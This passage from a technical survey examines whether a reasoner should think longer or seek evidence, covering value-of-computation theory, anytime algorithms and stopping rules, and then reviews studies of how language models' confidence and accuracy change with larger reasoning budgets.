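Young concludes that there are three categories: chance, uncertainty that more of the same data would remove, and uncertainty that only data from a different source would remove. The title overstates the result, since the red ticket's uncertainty is also reducible. Young anticipates the reply that "reducible" only ever meant reducible by some possible data, and answers that anyone who says this concedes the need to specify which data. Young adds that many systems collect more of the usual samples for their most uncertain cases, which would be wasted effort here.

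More data can even increase the standard measure of epistemic uncertainty. Suppose two coins have landed out of sight, and a learner wants to know how the second one fell. Knowing how the first fell would not help, so none of the uncertainty counts as epistemic. If the learner then finds out that the coins match, knowing the first would settle the question, so the whole bit of uncertainty counts as epistemic, even though the learner's credence in heads is still 0.5.

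Young agrees with Alamri and colleagues that whether uncertainty can be reduced depends on what one can add. Alamri and colleagues treat data as a single resource, while Young shows that it must be treated as several. Other researchers still defend the old two-way split, as long as one first states what can change. The remaining dispute seems to be more about vocabulary than mathematics.

Young tested *ensembles*, groups of separately trained networks whose disagreement serves as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Each group had eight networks, trained on many repetitions of a problem like the one with the boxes, except that the red tickets matched the secret toss only 90% of the time. The true epistemic uncertainty was 0.368 throughout, in natural units of entropy, but the disagreement between the networks fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035 at the end. This happened because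 all eight networks had learned that the best prediction was 50%, not because computation was resolving the uncertainty.

Neither framework accounts for computation done while answering. Suppose the red tickets showed the parity of a distant digit of pi instead of the result of a coin toss. Drawing a red ticket would reveal the parity, but so would a long enough calculation without any tickets. One could treat the result of that calculation as another observation in Young's formulas, but the formulas assume a coherent learner, who would already know the result.

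### What blocks a transfer to language models

In *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025) apply to language models the idea of naming a resource. They count uncertainty as epistemic if an available experiment, such as asking the user to clarify a question or retrieving a document, would reduce it. They measure the reduction as the entropy of the model's answers without the text the experiment returns, minus the average entropy with it. By this standard, earlier work was wrong to treat uncertainty from ambiguous questions as irreducible, because a clarifying question can resolve the ambiguity.

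The same measure could be applied to computation by using the model's own reasoning as the extra text. For it to behave like the computational variance in a Gaussian process, the model's answers would need the martingale property, which nothing guarantees. A model without this property might split its immediate answers evenly between yes and no, then say yes every time it reasons at length. By this measure, reasoning would have removed a full bit of uncertainty, even if the correct answer were no. The measure also can't forecast the effect of reasoning, because calculating it requires running the reasoning first.

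The exact split in Gaussian process regression relies on conditions that a language model answering questions does not meet. There is no set of equations that the model's answer must solve, no known number of steps that will complete the work, and no agreed prior over what the rest of a reasoning trace will contain. Each step of the regression is also correct apart from rounding, so the combined variance never rises, but a language model can make a mistake halfway through and become more confident in a wrong answer.

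Even a model that made no mistakes would base each step on the previous ones, as conjugate gradients do. That dependence alone made the Gaussian process method miscalibrated, even though everything else about the calculation was known. The dependence would probably be harder to correct for in a language model, which may change its whole approach after one unexpected result.

The decomposition by Alamri and colleagues does not need equations for the answer, but it does need the true probabilities, which are rarely available outside artificial problems. Its entries for computation, data and capacity would also be the same whether a model thinks for a second or an hour, because answering a question does not change how the model was trained.

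## Choosing between thinking longer and looking for evidence

A reasoner can act sensibly without knowing exactly how much of its uncertainty comes from limited computation and how much from missing evidence. It needs to estimate roughly how much another minute of computation or another observation would improve its decision, and how much time and other resources each would take. Decision theorists have studied this comparison since the 1950s, and their methods also apply to reasoners that can't write down the calculation they have left to do.

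### Counting the cost of thinking

The economist Herbert Simon argued that real decision makers have too little time and calculating power to find the best option, and that a theory of rational choice should account for this. His subject became known as *bounded rationality*. In 1958 he described the goal as the "least-cost or best-return decision, net of computational costs" (quoted in Hansen and Zilberstein, 2001, *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms*).

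Simon mostly studied *satisficing*, which means searching until an option reaches a preset aspiration level. Someone selling a car might accept the first offer above £5,000. The seller doesn't have to forecast what further searching would bring, but does have to choose the £5,000 threshold. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, note that researchers could calculate the best aspiration level for certain problems, but that this work produced no general method.

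I. J. Good, whose changing probabilities appeared earlier, distinguished two standards. Type I rationality follows decision theory whatever the reasoning costs. Type II rationality is "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". One way to write it is that the reasoner chooses the sequence of computations s that maximises

E[U(a_s)] − C(s),

where a_s is the action it will take after those computations, U is the value of the result and C(s) is the cost of computing. This gives one answer to Savage's question about the remote digit of pi. A Type II reasoner would not calculate the digit if the calculation cost more than the prize.

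### The value of a computation

To use Good's standard, a reasoner has to estimate what a computation is worth before doing it. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Selecting Computations*, trace the method to Ronald Howard's 1966 theory of the value of information, which J. E. Matheson applied to computation two years later. For each possible result, the reasoner works out how good its best action would then be. It averages these figures, then subtracts the value of its best action now and the cost of getting the result:

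value = E[max U(a | result)] − max U(a) − cost,

where each maximum is over the available actions a. If the result comes from an observation, this is the *value of information*. If it comes from a calculation, it is the *value of computation*.

The same formula gives the value of a computation and the value of an observation, but the two values behave differently. A logically omniscient reasoner would gain nothing from a computation, because it would already know the result, but it might gain from an observation. A limited reasoner may gain little from an observation if it can't work out what the observation implies.

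Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989) applied the idea to intensive care in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*. A 75-year-old woman suddenly has difficulty breathing, and a computer must advise whether to put her on a ventilator. If she is in respiratory failure, delay could lead to cardiac arrest. If she isn't, the ventilator exposes her to a long hospital stay and a risk of pneumonia. The computer has her symptoms and a network of medical probabilities, but it needs time to work out what they imply.

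Horvitz and colleagues use φ for the probability of respiratory failure that the computer would report if it finished the calculation. In our notation, φ is the level at which c(t, E) settles. Until the calculation is finished, the computer has a probability distribution over φ, and if it must advise immediately, it should use the average of that distribution. Its uncertainty about φ is compute-limited, because finishing the calculation would remove it. But if φ turned out to be 0.5, the computer would still be unsure about respiratory failure, and only a further medical test could reduce that doubt.

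Suppose, with invented numbers, that needless ventilation does 1 unit of harm and leaving respiratory failure untreated does 3. The computer should then recommend the ventilator if the probability of respiratory failure is above 0.25. In the first row of the table, φ is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5, and in the second, 0.4 or 0.8.

| Possible values of φ | Expected harm if it advises now | Expected harm after finishing | Value of finishing, before costs |
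|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 or 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 0.4 or 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

The spread of later credence is 0.04 in both rows, but the calculation is useful only in the first, where its result could change the advice. In the second row, the computer should recommend the ventilator whatever the result.

Horvitz and colleagues tested an algorithm that puts upper and lower bounds on φ and gradually tightens them. On a network of 37 medical variables, the gap between the bounds halved about every 36 seconds on a computer of the time, reaching about 0.25 after 72 seconds. The full calculation, divided one way into 144 parts of 12 seconds each, would have taken almost half an hour. The computer could often stop much earlier because both bounds were already on the same side of the threshold for treatment.

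Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald treated computations as one more type of action. As Schut and Wooldridge, in *The control of reasoning in resource-bounded agents*, explain, their reasoner always has a default action, the one it would take if it stopped now. At each moment it either takes that action or does a computation that might replace it. Russell and Wefald usually estimated the value of a computation as if the reasoner would have to act straight afterwards. In the notation of Hay and colleagues, this one-step estimate of the result of computing is

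E[−c + max μ_i(S₁)],

where c is the cost of the computation, S₁ is what the reasoner will know after it, and μ_i(S₁) is the expected value of action i at that point. The reasoner computes if this figure is higher than the expected value of its default action.

Hay and colleagues also prove that if each computation subtracts c from the reasoner's utility, the best strategy uses on average no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by c. Suppose a correct answer to a yes-or-no question is worth 1 and the reasoner initially gives each answer a probability of 0.5. Perfect information is then worth 0.5, so if each computation subtracts 0.1, the best strategy uses at most five on average. It may sometimes be right to do many more, because the utility lost to earlier computations doesn't affect whether the next one is worthwhile.

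### Bounded optimality

Russell and Subramanian argue that designers should look for the best program rather than the best action or the best sequence of computations. A chess program that searches every line of play will eventually find the right move, but it may take 10^50 times too long. Working out the ideal search for each move also takes time, and is often harder than choosing the move.

A *bounded-optimal* program for a machine M and a range of tasks **E** is

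l_opt = argmax V(l, M, **E**),

where the maximum is over every program l that the machine can run, and V is how well the machine performs on average when it runs l. V includes the effect of delay, so a chess program that loses on time gets no credit for the move it was about to find. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2^(2^26) different programs, and at least one of them must have the best expected results at tournament chess.

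This guarantees that some program meets the standard, though nobody may know which one. Russell and Subramanian found bounded-optimal programs only for simple machines that run a fixed sequence of decision procedures, such as a device that sorts each letter before the next arrives. The definition doesn't require a program to distinguish compute-limited from underdetermined questions. But if computation helps with some tasks and observation helps with others, a program that can distinguish them will generally score higher.

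### Anytime algorithms

A reasoner can trade time against quality only if it has a usable answer when it stops early. An *anytime algorithm* always has an answer available, and the answer tends to improve the longer the algorithm runs. Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy introduced the term in the 1980s, and Eric Horvitz developed almost the same idea under the name "flexible computation".

One version, an *interruptible* algorithm, can be stopped at any moment without warning and still give a useful answer. The other, a *contract* algorithm, needs to know its running time in advance and may have nothing useful if it is stopped sooner. To make a contract algorithm interruptible, one can run it for 1 second, then again for 2, 4, 8 and so on, and keep the last finished answer. If the interruption comes after the first second, the last finished run lasted more than a quarter of the total time, so the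 slowdown is at most fourfold.

A *performance profile* gives the expected quality of an algorithm's answer as a function of its running time. Researchers usually estimate it from many earlier runs. In an example from Russell and Subramanian, a machine has three procedures. The first takes 2 seconds and gives an answer of quality 0.2, the second takes 5 seconds and gives 0.5, and the third takes 7 seconds and gives 0.7. If the machine knows it has exactly 7 seconds, it should run only the third. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time in the next 10 seconds, the third procedure alone has an expected quality of 0.21. Running all three in order gives 0.25, even though the third never finishes.

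Profiles also show how to divide time between tasks. Schut and Wooldridge describe Boddy and Dean's robot courier, which has one algorithm for improving the order of its deliveries and another for planning its path between them. A scheduler gives each slice of time to the algorithm whose profile rises more steeply at that point. This is optimal if both algorithms have diminishing returns, meaning that each extra second helps no more than the one before.

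### When to stop

An average profile can't show whether the present run is going well. Hansen and Zilberstein therefore use a *dynamic* performance profile, Pr(q_j | q_i, Δt), which is the probability that an answer of quality q_i now will have quality q_j after a further time Δt. Their simplest stopping rule estimates the gain from one more step:

Σ_j Pr(q_j | q_i, Δt) U(q_j, t + Δt) − U(q_i, t).

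U(q, t) is the value of an answer of quality q at time t, so it already accounts for any value lost to delay. The program continues while the estimate is positive.

For example, suppose each second of computation subtracts 0.05 from the value of the result. An answer of quality 0.6 has a 50% chance of rising to 0.8 in the next second. The expected improvement is 0.1, so the program should continue. Once the answer reaches 0.8, it has a 20% chance of rising to 0.9 in the next second. The expected improvement is then only 0.02, so the program should stop.

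Hansen and Zilberstein prove that this rule is optimal if the estimate costs almost nothing to make and, once it has reached zero or below, further time and better answers never make it positive again. Diminishing returns and a steady or rising cost of time are enough for the second condition. Otherwise one can work backwards from the last possible moment, using

V(q_i, t) = max{U(q_i, t), Σ_j Pr(q_j | q_i, Δt) V(q_j, t + Δt)}.

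The options are to stop now or to continue and make the best choice at every later step. An extended version also accounts for the time spent checking on progress, and sets how long to run before the next check.

The rule requires a program to measure the quality of its current answer, and often it can't. In Hansen and Zilberstein's example, a program looks for the shortest route through a set of cities. A route of length 260 is nearly perfect if the shortest possible one is 250 but very poor if the shortest is 100, and the program can't determine which until it has solved the problem.

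### A bet on a yes-or-no answer

The same arithmetic applies to choosing between computing and observing. Suppose a reasoner must answer a yes-or-no question, has a credence of 0.5 in each answer, and earns 1 point for a correct one. It can give up 0.1 points to do a computation that has a 60% chance of settling the question, and it can give up 0.2 points to make an observation that has a 90% chance. If an attempt fails, the credence stays at 0.5 and the other option's chance of success is unchanged.

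If the reasoner answers now, it can expect 0.50. Computing first gives 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.1, or 0.70. Observing first gives 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 − 0.2, or 0.75. If the question is underdetermined, the computation can't settle it, and computing first gives only 0.5 − 0.1, or 0.40.

If the reasoner can observe or compute but not both, observing is slightly better. If no observation is available, it should compute in the original case and answer at once in the underdetermined one. The results below are for a reasoner that can try one and then the other.

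| Plan | Both can help | Only the observation can help | Only the computation can help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer now | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Compute, then answer | 0.70 | 0.40 | **0.70** |
| Observe, then answer | 0.75 | **0.75** | 0.30 |
| Compute, then observe if still unsure | **0.80** | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Observe, then compute if still unsure | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.50 |

The reasoner's credence is 0.5 in every column, but the best plan is different in each, so the reasoner can't choose a plan from its credence alone. When neither thinking longer nor looking for evidence can help, it should answer immediately.

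Labelling the uncertainty correctly wouldn't be enough either. Uncertainty about the digit of pi at position 10^100 is compute-limited, but the computation is out of reach, and the poker player's doubt before she counts is of both kinds. A reasoner needs to estimate how much thinking longer or gathering evidence would change its decision, and weigh that against the resources each would use.

The estimate can be rough. Suppose the reasoner isn't sure whether it is in the first or second column of the table, and assigns probability u to the question being underdetermined. The computation then has a 0.6 × (1 − u) chance of success. Computing before observing is better when u is below 1/4. If no observation is available, computing is better than answering at once when u is below 2/3. A reasoner choosing what to do next often only needs to know which side of such a threshold u is on, even though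 no program can decide in general whether a question is settled.

The table also assumes that evidence arrives only when the reasoner asks for it. *Intelligence Under Time Constraints* (Zhang, 2026) considers evidence that arrives in pieces, as when a person is still speaking. A system that starts computing early may have to discard the work, while one that waits may run out of time. In Zhang's invented example, four blocks of text arrive over 4 seconds, and an answer is due at 4.5 seconds. If the question comes first, the system can count only what matters and answer at 4.25 seconds, using 1.25 seconds of processing. If the question comes last, the same method misses the deadline, giving an answer at 5.25 seconds. Indexing everything as it arrives would meet the deadline but use 3.25 seconds of processing. If the system is limited to 2.75 seconds of processing, it can't build the index and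 may do best to guess the question in advance. The finished text and question are identical in each case, so the value of a computation depends partly on when the evidence arrives.

### The cost of deciding whether to think

Estimating the value of a computation also takes computation, which leads to a regress. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015) describe it in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*. A reasoner that lacks the resources to find the plan π with the highest value U(π) might maximise U(π) − C(π) instead, where C(π) is a penalty for the resources used to evaluate the plan. But maximising this difference, U′(π), takes resources too. Accounting for them creates another maximisation problem, and so on without end, with each problem typically harder than the last.

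Ortega and colleagues avoid the regress by supposing that the reasoner keeps improving its plan until something interrupts it at a moment it couldn't foresee, so it never chooses when to stop. To an observer, the reasoner appears to have weighed the value of the plan against the effort of thinking. This describes many limited reasoners well, but it is little help to one that can choose between thinking, observing and answering. Ortega and colleagues accept that such a reasoner can still usefully reason about its own reasoning, but deny that this provides a complete theory of bounded rationality.

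Russell and Subramanian end the regress by making the designer responsible for finding a bounded-optimal program. That program may estimate the value of computation, and its score already accounts for the time those estimates take. To find it, the designer needs to know what tasks it will face.

A system can also do most of the computation in advance. Hansen and Zilberstein's backward calculation takes roughly m² × n operations for m levels of quality and n time steps. With 100 levels and 1,000 steps, that is about ten million operations. A computer does them once, then looks up each decision in a table. Training a language model to ration its thinking similarly shifts computation to before the model is used.

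The regress seems to be a minor problem unless the decision about how long to think has to be perfect. In the bet above, choosing well often gains 0.2 or more, so a reasoner that gives up 0.01 to make a rough estimate and then acts on it has little reason to ask whether 0.01 was the ideal amount.

### Computations that help only together

One-step estimates fail when no single computation would change the decision but several together would. Suppose the question is whether the sum of two uncomputed digits of pi is even, a correct answer is worth 1 point, and computing each digit subtracts 0.1. Knowing one digit leaves the credence at 0.5, so the one-step value of computing either is −0.1. A reasoner that looks only one step ahead will therefore answer immediately, with an expected score of 0.5. Computing both digits would settle the question and give a score of 0.8.

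Hay and colleagues prove that the one-step estimate can wrongly favour stopping but never wrongly favours computing. A reasoner can therefore trust the estimate more when it favours computing, provided the reasoner's probabilities are sound.

One remedy is to look further ahead. Hansen and Zilberstein's backward calculation includes every later step, so it can favour continuing through a long period without progress if the profile shows a large improvement afterwards. Hay and colleagues propose a "blinkered" method that requires less computation. It evaluates any number of computations together, as long as they all concern the same action. In simulated choices between 25 actions, where each computation was one random trial of one action, it did significantly better than the other methods they tried. The one-step method stopped improving once no single trial could change its choice, even when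 the penalty for each trial was very small.

They also gave a program that plays the board game Go a rough upper limit on the value of further simulations, and let it save unused simulations for later moves. On a small board, it won up to 64% of games against the original program. The limit applied only to the first move of each simulated game, because later moves affect the decision in ways the theory doesn't yet cover. The blinkered method can still miss combinations of computations about different actions.

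*Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (Oh and Gobet, 2025) describes models of human planning that count the later computations a thought makes possible as part of its value. That would give the right answer for the two digits, but only if the reasoner knows that the second digit would complete the calculation. Someone in the middle of an unfamiliar proof often doesn't know what remains.

### Profiles from the wrong problems

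A performance profile may not apply to problems unlike those used to measure it. Horvitz and colleagues measured their 36-second halving time by adding single pieces of evidence to one medical network, and another network might behave quite differently. A reasoner that learns its profile on easy problems may stop too soon on hard ones. If it has seen only problems that computation can solve, its profile will also predict progress on an underdetermined question.

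Some profiles carry over. Horsch and Poole (2013) built a model of the value of computation from data on an anytime algorithm that constructs plans for decisions under uncertainty. They applied the model to different problems and found that two features of the algorithm gave reasonable estimates. Svegliato, Wray and Zilberstein (2018), in *Meta-Level Control of Anytime Algorithms with Online Performance Prediction*, predict an algorithm's further progress while it works on the current problem, so they need no earlier problems or other preparation. Guaranteed bounds, like those on the ventilator patient's probability, also give some protection, because if both bounds are on the same side of the threshold, the decision is safe even if the forecast of further progress was wrong.

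Prediction during the run works best when progress is visible and fairly smooth, as when a program can measure its delivery route getting shorter. A search for the seed of a pseudorandom generator shows no progress until it succeeds, so beforehand it looks the same whether it is close to succeeding or there is no seed to find. Many yes-or-no questions are similar, because the only sign of progress may be the reasoner's own confidence, which can rise even when the answer is wrong.

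## What happens to a model's confidence when it thinks longer

If a language model can tell when more computation would help, longer thinking should raise its average confidence only where its answers also become more accurate. Researchers can check this by giving a model the same questions with different thinking budgets, measuring c(t, E) at several values of t while keeping E fixed. The confidence is usually in the claim "my answer is correct", so the answer it refers to may change from one budget to the next.

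### Setting the budget

A language model writes its reasoning in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Researchers who can run the model themselves can make it reason for an exact number of tokens. *Is That Your Final Answer?* (Jurayj, Cheng and Van Durme, 2025) does this with a technique called budget forcing. If the model tries to stop thinking before it reaches that number, the software replaces its end-of-thinking marker with the word "Wait", and the model continues. When it reaches the number, the software inserts the marker and the model has to answer. Companies that sell access to their models usually offer coarser controls, such as low, medium and high reasoning effort. Some researchers just ask the model for a brief or a thorough solution.

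Capping a model's tokens can change which questions it answers as well as how long it thinks, because a low cap may stop it before it reaches an answer. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* by Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), DeepSeek-Reasoner gave no usable reply to 88.8% of questions when it had 2,000 tokens, because it used them all on thinking. With 16,000 tokens it replied to every question. Its median error was 5.9% with 2,000 tokens and 24.2% with 16,000, but the few questions it answered with 2,000 were probably the easy ones.

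Budget forcing also adds words such as "Wait" to the reasoning. Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, found that phrases containing "wait" were among those most strongly associated with both high and low confidence. An inserted "Wait" might therefore change a model's confidence through the word itself as well as the extra computation.

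### Reading and scoring confidence

Researchers commonly measure a model's confidence in three ways. They can multiply together the probabilities the model assigned to each token in its answer. If each digit of a three-digit answer has a probability of 0.9, the answer has a probability of about 0.73. They can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. Or they can ask it the same question many times and see how often the answers agree. *Semantic entropy*, a version of this third method, groups answers that mean the same thing and calculates the entropy of the groups. Ten identical answers have an entropy of 0, and an even split between two answers has an entropy of 1 bit.

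These readings can disagree on a single question. Suppose a model firmly concludes A in half its runs and B in the other half. The answer tokens will have a probability near 1 in every run, because they only repeat that run's conclusion, but the agreement between runs will be 50%. The stated percentage could be anything. Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, note that a model may give one answer with 100% confidence in one run and a different answer with 95% in another. Agreement can also mislead, because all the runs may share the same mistake.

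Researchers also score confidence in different ways. To compute *calibration error*, they group answers by confidence, take the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average those differences. *AUROC* is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. If it gives 60% confidence every time, its calibration error is 0, but its AUROC is only 0.5. If it gives 100% for every correct answer and 90% for every wrong one, its AUROC is 1, but its calibration error is 0.36. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) reports a result close to the first case, in which one training method gave a model a calibration error of 0.023 and an AUROC of 0.508 on mathematics problems.

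### Questions that need more computation

Jurayj and colleagues tested two models, DeepSeek-R1-32B and s1-32B, on 30 hard problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition. They gave the models budgets from 500 to 8,000 tokens and measured confidence from the answer tokens. Both models solved more problems with larger budgets. R1-32B's average confidence in its correct answers also rose, even as it found more of them.

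The models then abstained whenever their confidence was below a threshold. With a high threshold, a larger budget sometimes lowered the accuracy of the answers given, because the models answered more questions. For example, a model might answer five problems at a low budget, all correctly, and fifteen at a high budget, twelve of them correctly. Its accuracy would fall from 100% to 80%, although it had solved seven more problems.

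A score that penalises mistakes avoids this difficulty. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses r points, a calibrated model with confidence p should answer when p is above r/(1 + r). This threshold is 0.5 for a penalty of 1 point and about 0.95 for a penalty of 20. With a 1-point penalty, both models scored much higher with a threshold of 0.95 than when they answered everything. R1-32B scored much higher than s1-32B at large budgets, although the two were about equal when they had to answer every question. This suggests that R1-32B's confidence was a better guide to which of its answers were right.

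However, enough correct reasoning would solve every AIME problem. A model whose confidence rose with every extra token, whatever the question, would also grow more confident in its correct answers. Testing whether the rise depends on computation being useful requires a comparison with questions that thinking can't settle.

*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared low and high reasoning effort in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, which stated their own confidence. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, higher effort raised average accuracy by 10.8 points and lowered calibration error by 5.5 points. On SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts, accuracy rose only a little and calibration error rose by much more.

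If the models were overconfident throughout, their calibration error was their average confidence minus their accuracy. On GPQA, their confidence must then have risen by about 5 points, because otherwise the error would have fallen by 10.8 points, as much as accuracy rose. On SimpleQA, confidence must have risen by more than the calibration error did. So the models seem to have become more confident on both sets, although longer thinking made them much more accurate only on GPQA.

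Mei and colleagues also looked at questions that a model got wrong at every level of effort. On these, o3-mini's calibration error rose by 7 points and Claude's by 2. Accuracy on such questions is always zero, so these figures are increases in the models' confidence in wrong answers.

### Questions that need more knowledge

In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) tested 14 models on factual questions without access to outside sources. They told most of the models to answer only when sure, so a model's willingness to answer roughly measured its confidence. For most models, thinking longer did not consistently improve accuracy, and several gave more wrong answers. On SimpleQA, the share of questions answered wrongly rose by more than 15 points for OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and by 25 for its gpt-oss-20b. For gpt-oss-20b,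 95% of the new errors were on questions it had declined to answer when it thought less.

One of its reasoning traces shows how this can happen. The question was about the year of an award. The model considered a few possibilities and abstained when it thought only briefly. When it thought longer, it suggested that the year might be 2005, then became fairly sure of this wrong answer as it invented supporting details.

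Zhao and colleagues explain mathematically why accuracy stays flat on such questions. The model's parameters don't change while it thinks, so its reasoning can't contain more information about an obscure fact than the parameters do. Suppose a model learned nothing in training about a certain person's birthday, and all 365 days are equally likely. Any date it gives has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, whether it thinks for ten tokens or ten thousand. The question is underdetermined for that model, although a birth certificate would settle it. The theorem limits accuracy but not confidence. The model could still report a confidence of 1 in 365 after ten thousand tokens, so the extra wrong answers are a separate fault.

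They also gave GPT-5-mini the same research questions with and without a search tool. With the tool, more thinking raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without it, nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised the share of wrong answers by more than 10 percentage points. The model and questions were the same, so access to evidence must account for the difference. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of computation, because a model that thinks longer with a search tool can also find more evidence.

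Longer thinking can also make a model more overconfident when it judges how strong the evidence for a claim is. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change labels many statements in its reports with experts' confidence, from low to very high. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, hid the labels of 300 statements and asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to guess them. With no thinking, its guesses were on average 6% too high. With 384 tokens of thinking, they were 21.3% too high. For similar ratings of whether substances cause cancer, the excess rose from 15.6% to 35.6% with 320 tokens of thinking.

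This overconfidence differs from the kind Mei and colleagues measured. The model was estimating how confident the experts were, not how likely its own guess was to be right, and it could have been certain that the experts had low confidence. When Lacombe and colleagues let the model search the web, its accuracy on the climate statements rose from 45.0% to 88.3%. This suggests a lack of evidence had been the main limit, but the labels appear beside the statements in the published reports, so the model may have looked up the answers.

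Longer thinking doesn't always make models more confident when they lack knowledge. Hobor and colleagues asked eleven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, for 400 estimates, such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely conscientious, each with a range that the model was 95% sure contained the true figure. The ranges contained it only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and the effort setting. At higher effort, the ranges were wider relative to the estimates, but not significantly more likely to contain the true figure. The models may have become slightly more cautious, or they may have answered harder questions that they had failed to answer at low effort and given wider ranges for those.

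In a smaller test by Hobor and colleagues, web search made the estimates worse overall, raising the median error by 140% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 77% for Gemini 3 Pro. The questions were about figures that no published source gave directly, so a search could find related numbers but not the answer. Even when a model is limited by a lack of evidence, searching helps only if it finds the right evidence and the model uses it properly.

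### Longer thinking that improves confidence

Podolak and Verma found that longer thinking made a model's stated confidence better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones, even on factual questions. They gave R1-32B 270 questions from five collections and used budget forcing to lengthen its reasoning. On the factual questions, about 220 tokens of reasoning raised the AUROC of the model's stated confidence from 0.66 to 0.84. Accuracy barely changed, rising from 51% to 53%, so the improvement did not come from knowing more facts.

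Their explanation is that reasoning brings out alternative answers. If a model writes down three plausible dates before choosing one, it can take the spread of dates into account when it states its confidence. Semantic entropy, which compares ten separate answers, had an AUROC of 0.89 on the same questions using a similar number of tokens. In a further test on the whole collection, GPT-4o-mini read only R1-32B's reasoning traces. With about 3,400 tokens to read, it predicted which answers were right about as well as R1-32B did (AUROC 0.84 compared with 0.85).

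Podolak and Verma's results don't fully support their conclusion that the model has no hidden sense of its own uncertainty that it could report without reasoning. On factual questions, its stated confidence was better than chance even before it reasoned, and a model might hold information about its uncertainty that it can't put into words. The two models' confidence scores also correlated at only 0.57, so they were not simply extracting the same signal from the text.

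Extra computation can also make a model appropriately less confident. In *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence*, Guan, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models to find every solution to a problem. For example, three sets of numbers from 1 to 5 add up to 5: {5}, {1, 4} and {2, 3}. A model that lists only the first two has found 67% of the solutions, but may be nearly certain that its list is complete. Models that reasoned briefly had calibration errors above 78 points. Those that reasoned at length had errors at least 18 points lower, though the open-weight models' errors were still above 56 points.

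Most of these comparisons were between different models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, so training may explain some of the gap. Guan and colleagues came closer to varying only the budget by interrupting one model's reasoning after different numbers of rounds of reflection. With more rounds, the model found more solutions but became less confident that it had found them all. Its confidence fell even though the limit was computation, since the problems contained all the necessary information. The drop was an improvement because the model had started out far too confident.

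Ozaki and colleagues report that the length of a model's reasoning has no effect on its confidence. They tested seven models on multiple-choice questions and mainly studied how confidence varied with the phrases in the reasoning. Because harder questions tend to produce longer reasoning, a comparison across questions could show no effect of length even if thinking longer changed a model's confidence on each question.

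They also tested whether the phrases affect confidence by telling the models to avoid phrases associated with high confidence. Calibration error fell in six of the seven models, but it also fell in five when the models were told to use those phrases. In Phi-4 mini, a small model, it fell from 0.285 to 0.128 with the first instruction and to 0.132 with the second. The instructions affected calibration error, but the phrases' effect on confidence may not have been the reason.

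### Confidence before and after thinking

Finlay and colleagues measure a model's confidence before it starts thinking and again after it has answered. They argue that before thinking, the model should estimate its chance of solving the problem, and after answering, it should estimate the chance that its specific answer is right.

The CALIBER training method rewards the model for matching one confidence target before it thinks and another after. Suppose the model solves a problem in three of four attempts. The target before thinking is 0.75 in every attempt, and the target after thinking is 1 in the three successful attempts and 0 in the failed one. The later targets also average 0.75, so a model that was perfectly calibrated both before and after thinking, given what it knew at each point, would satisfy the martingale property for the claim "my answer will be correct".

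A model with 7 billion parameters had a calibration error of 0.028 on mathematics problems like those used in training, compared with 0.059 for the best method that used a single confidence reading. Its accuracy was 78.0%, about a point below that of a model trained only to answer correctly. Finlay and colleagues also tried swapping the two targets. On problems like those used in training, the swap slightly lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's calibration error but greatly raised that of a 30-billion-parameter model. On three unfamiliar sets of questions, both models had lower error with the original targets.

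On the unfamiliar questions, the smaller model's confidence rose by an average of 5.0 points during thinking when its answer was right and fell by 3.6 points when it was wrong. Both changes are in the right direction but small. On SimpleQA, where the models were right only about 5% of the time, the calibration errors were still 0.296 and 0.399, so training on mathematics hadn't corrected their overconfidence about obscure facts.

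As with the digit of pi and the coin toss, even a perfectly calibrated confidence of 0.5 before thinking wouldn't show what the model lacks. The model might slip in half its attempts at a calculation, or it might remember two possible dates for an event and be unable to choose between them.

### Why the results differ

The type of question predicts fairly well whether longer thinking will improve accuracy, but it predicts confidence less well. Zhao and colleagues gave two other models the same factual questions as gpt-oss-20b and the same instruction to answer only when sure. The two behaved quite differently from gpt-oss-20b, so the difference must come from the models. With more thinking, wrong answers on SimpleQA fell by 4.4 points for Grok-3 mini and by more than 12 for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. In 93% of the cases where Grok-3 mini avoided an earlier mistake, it did so by abstaining, and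 neither model recalled more facts.

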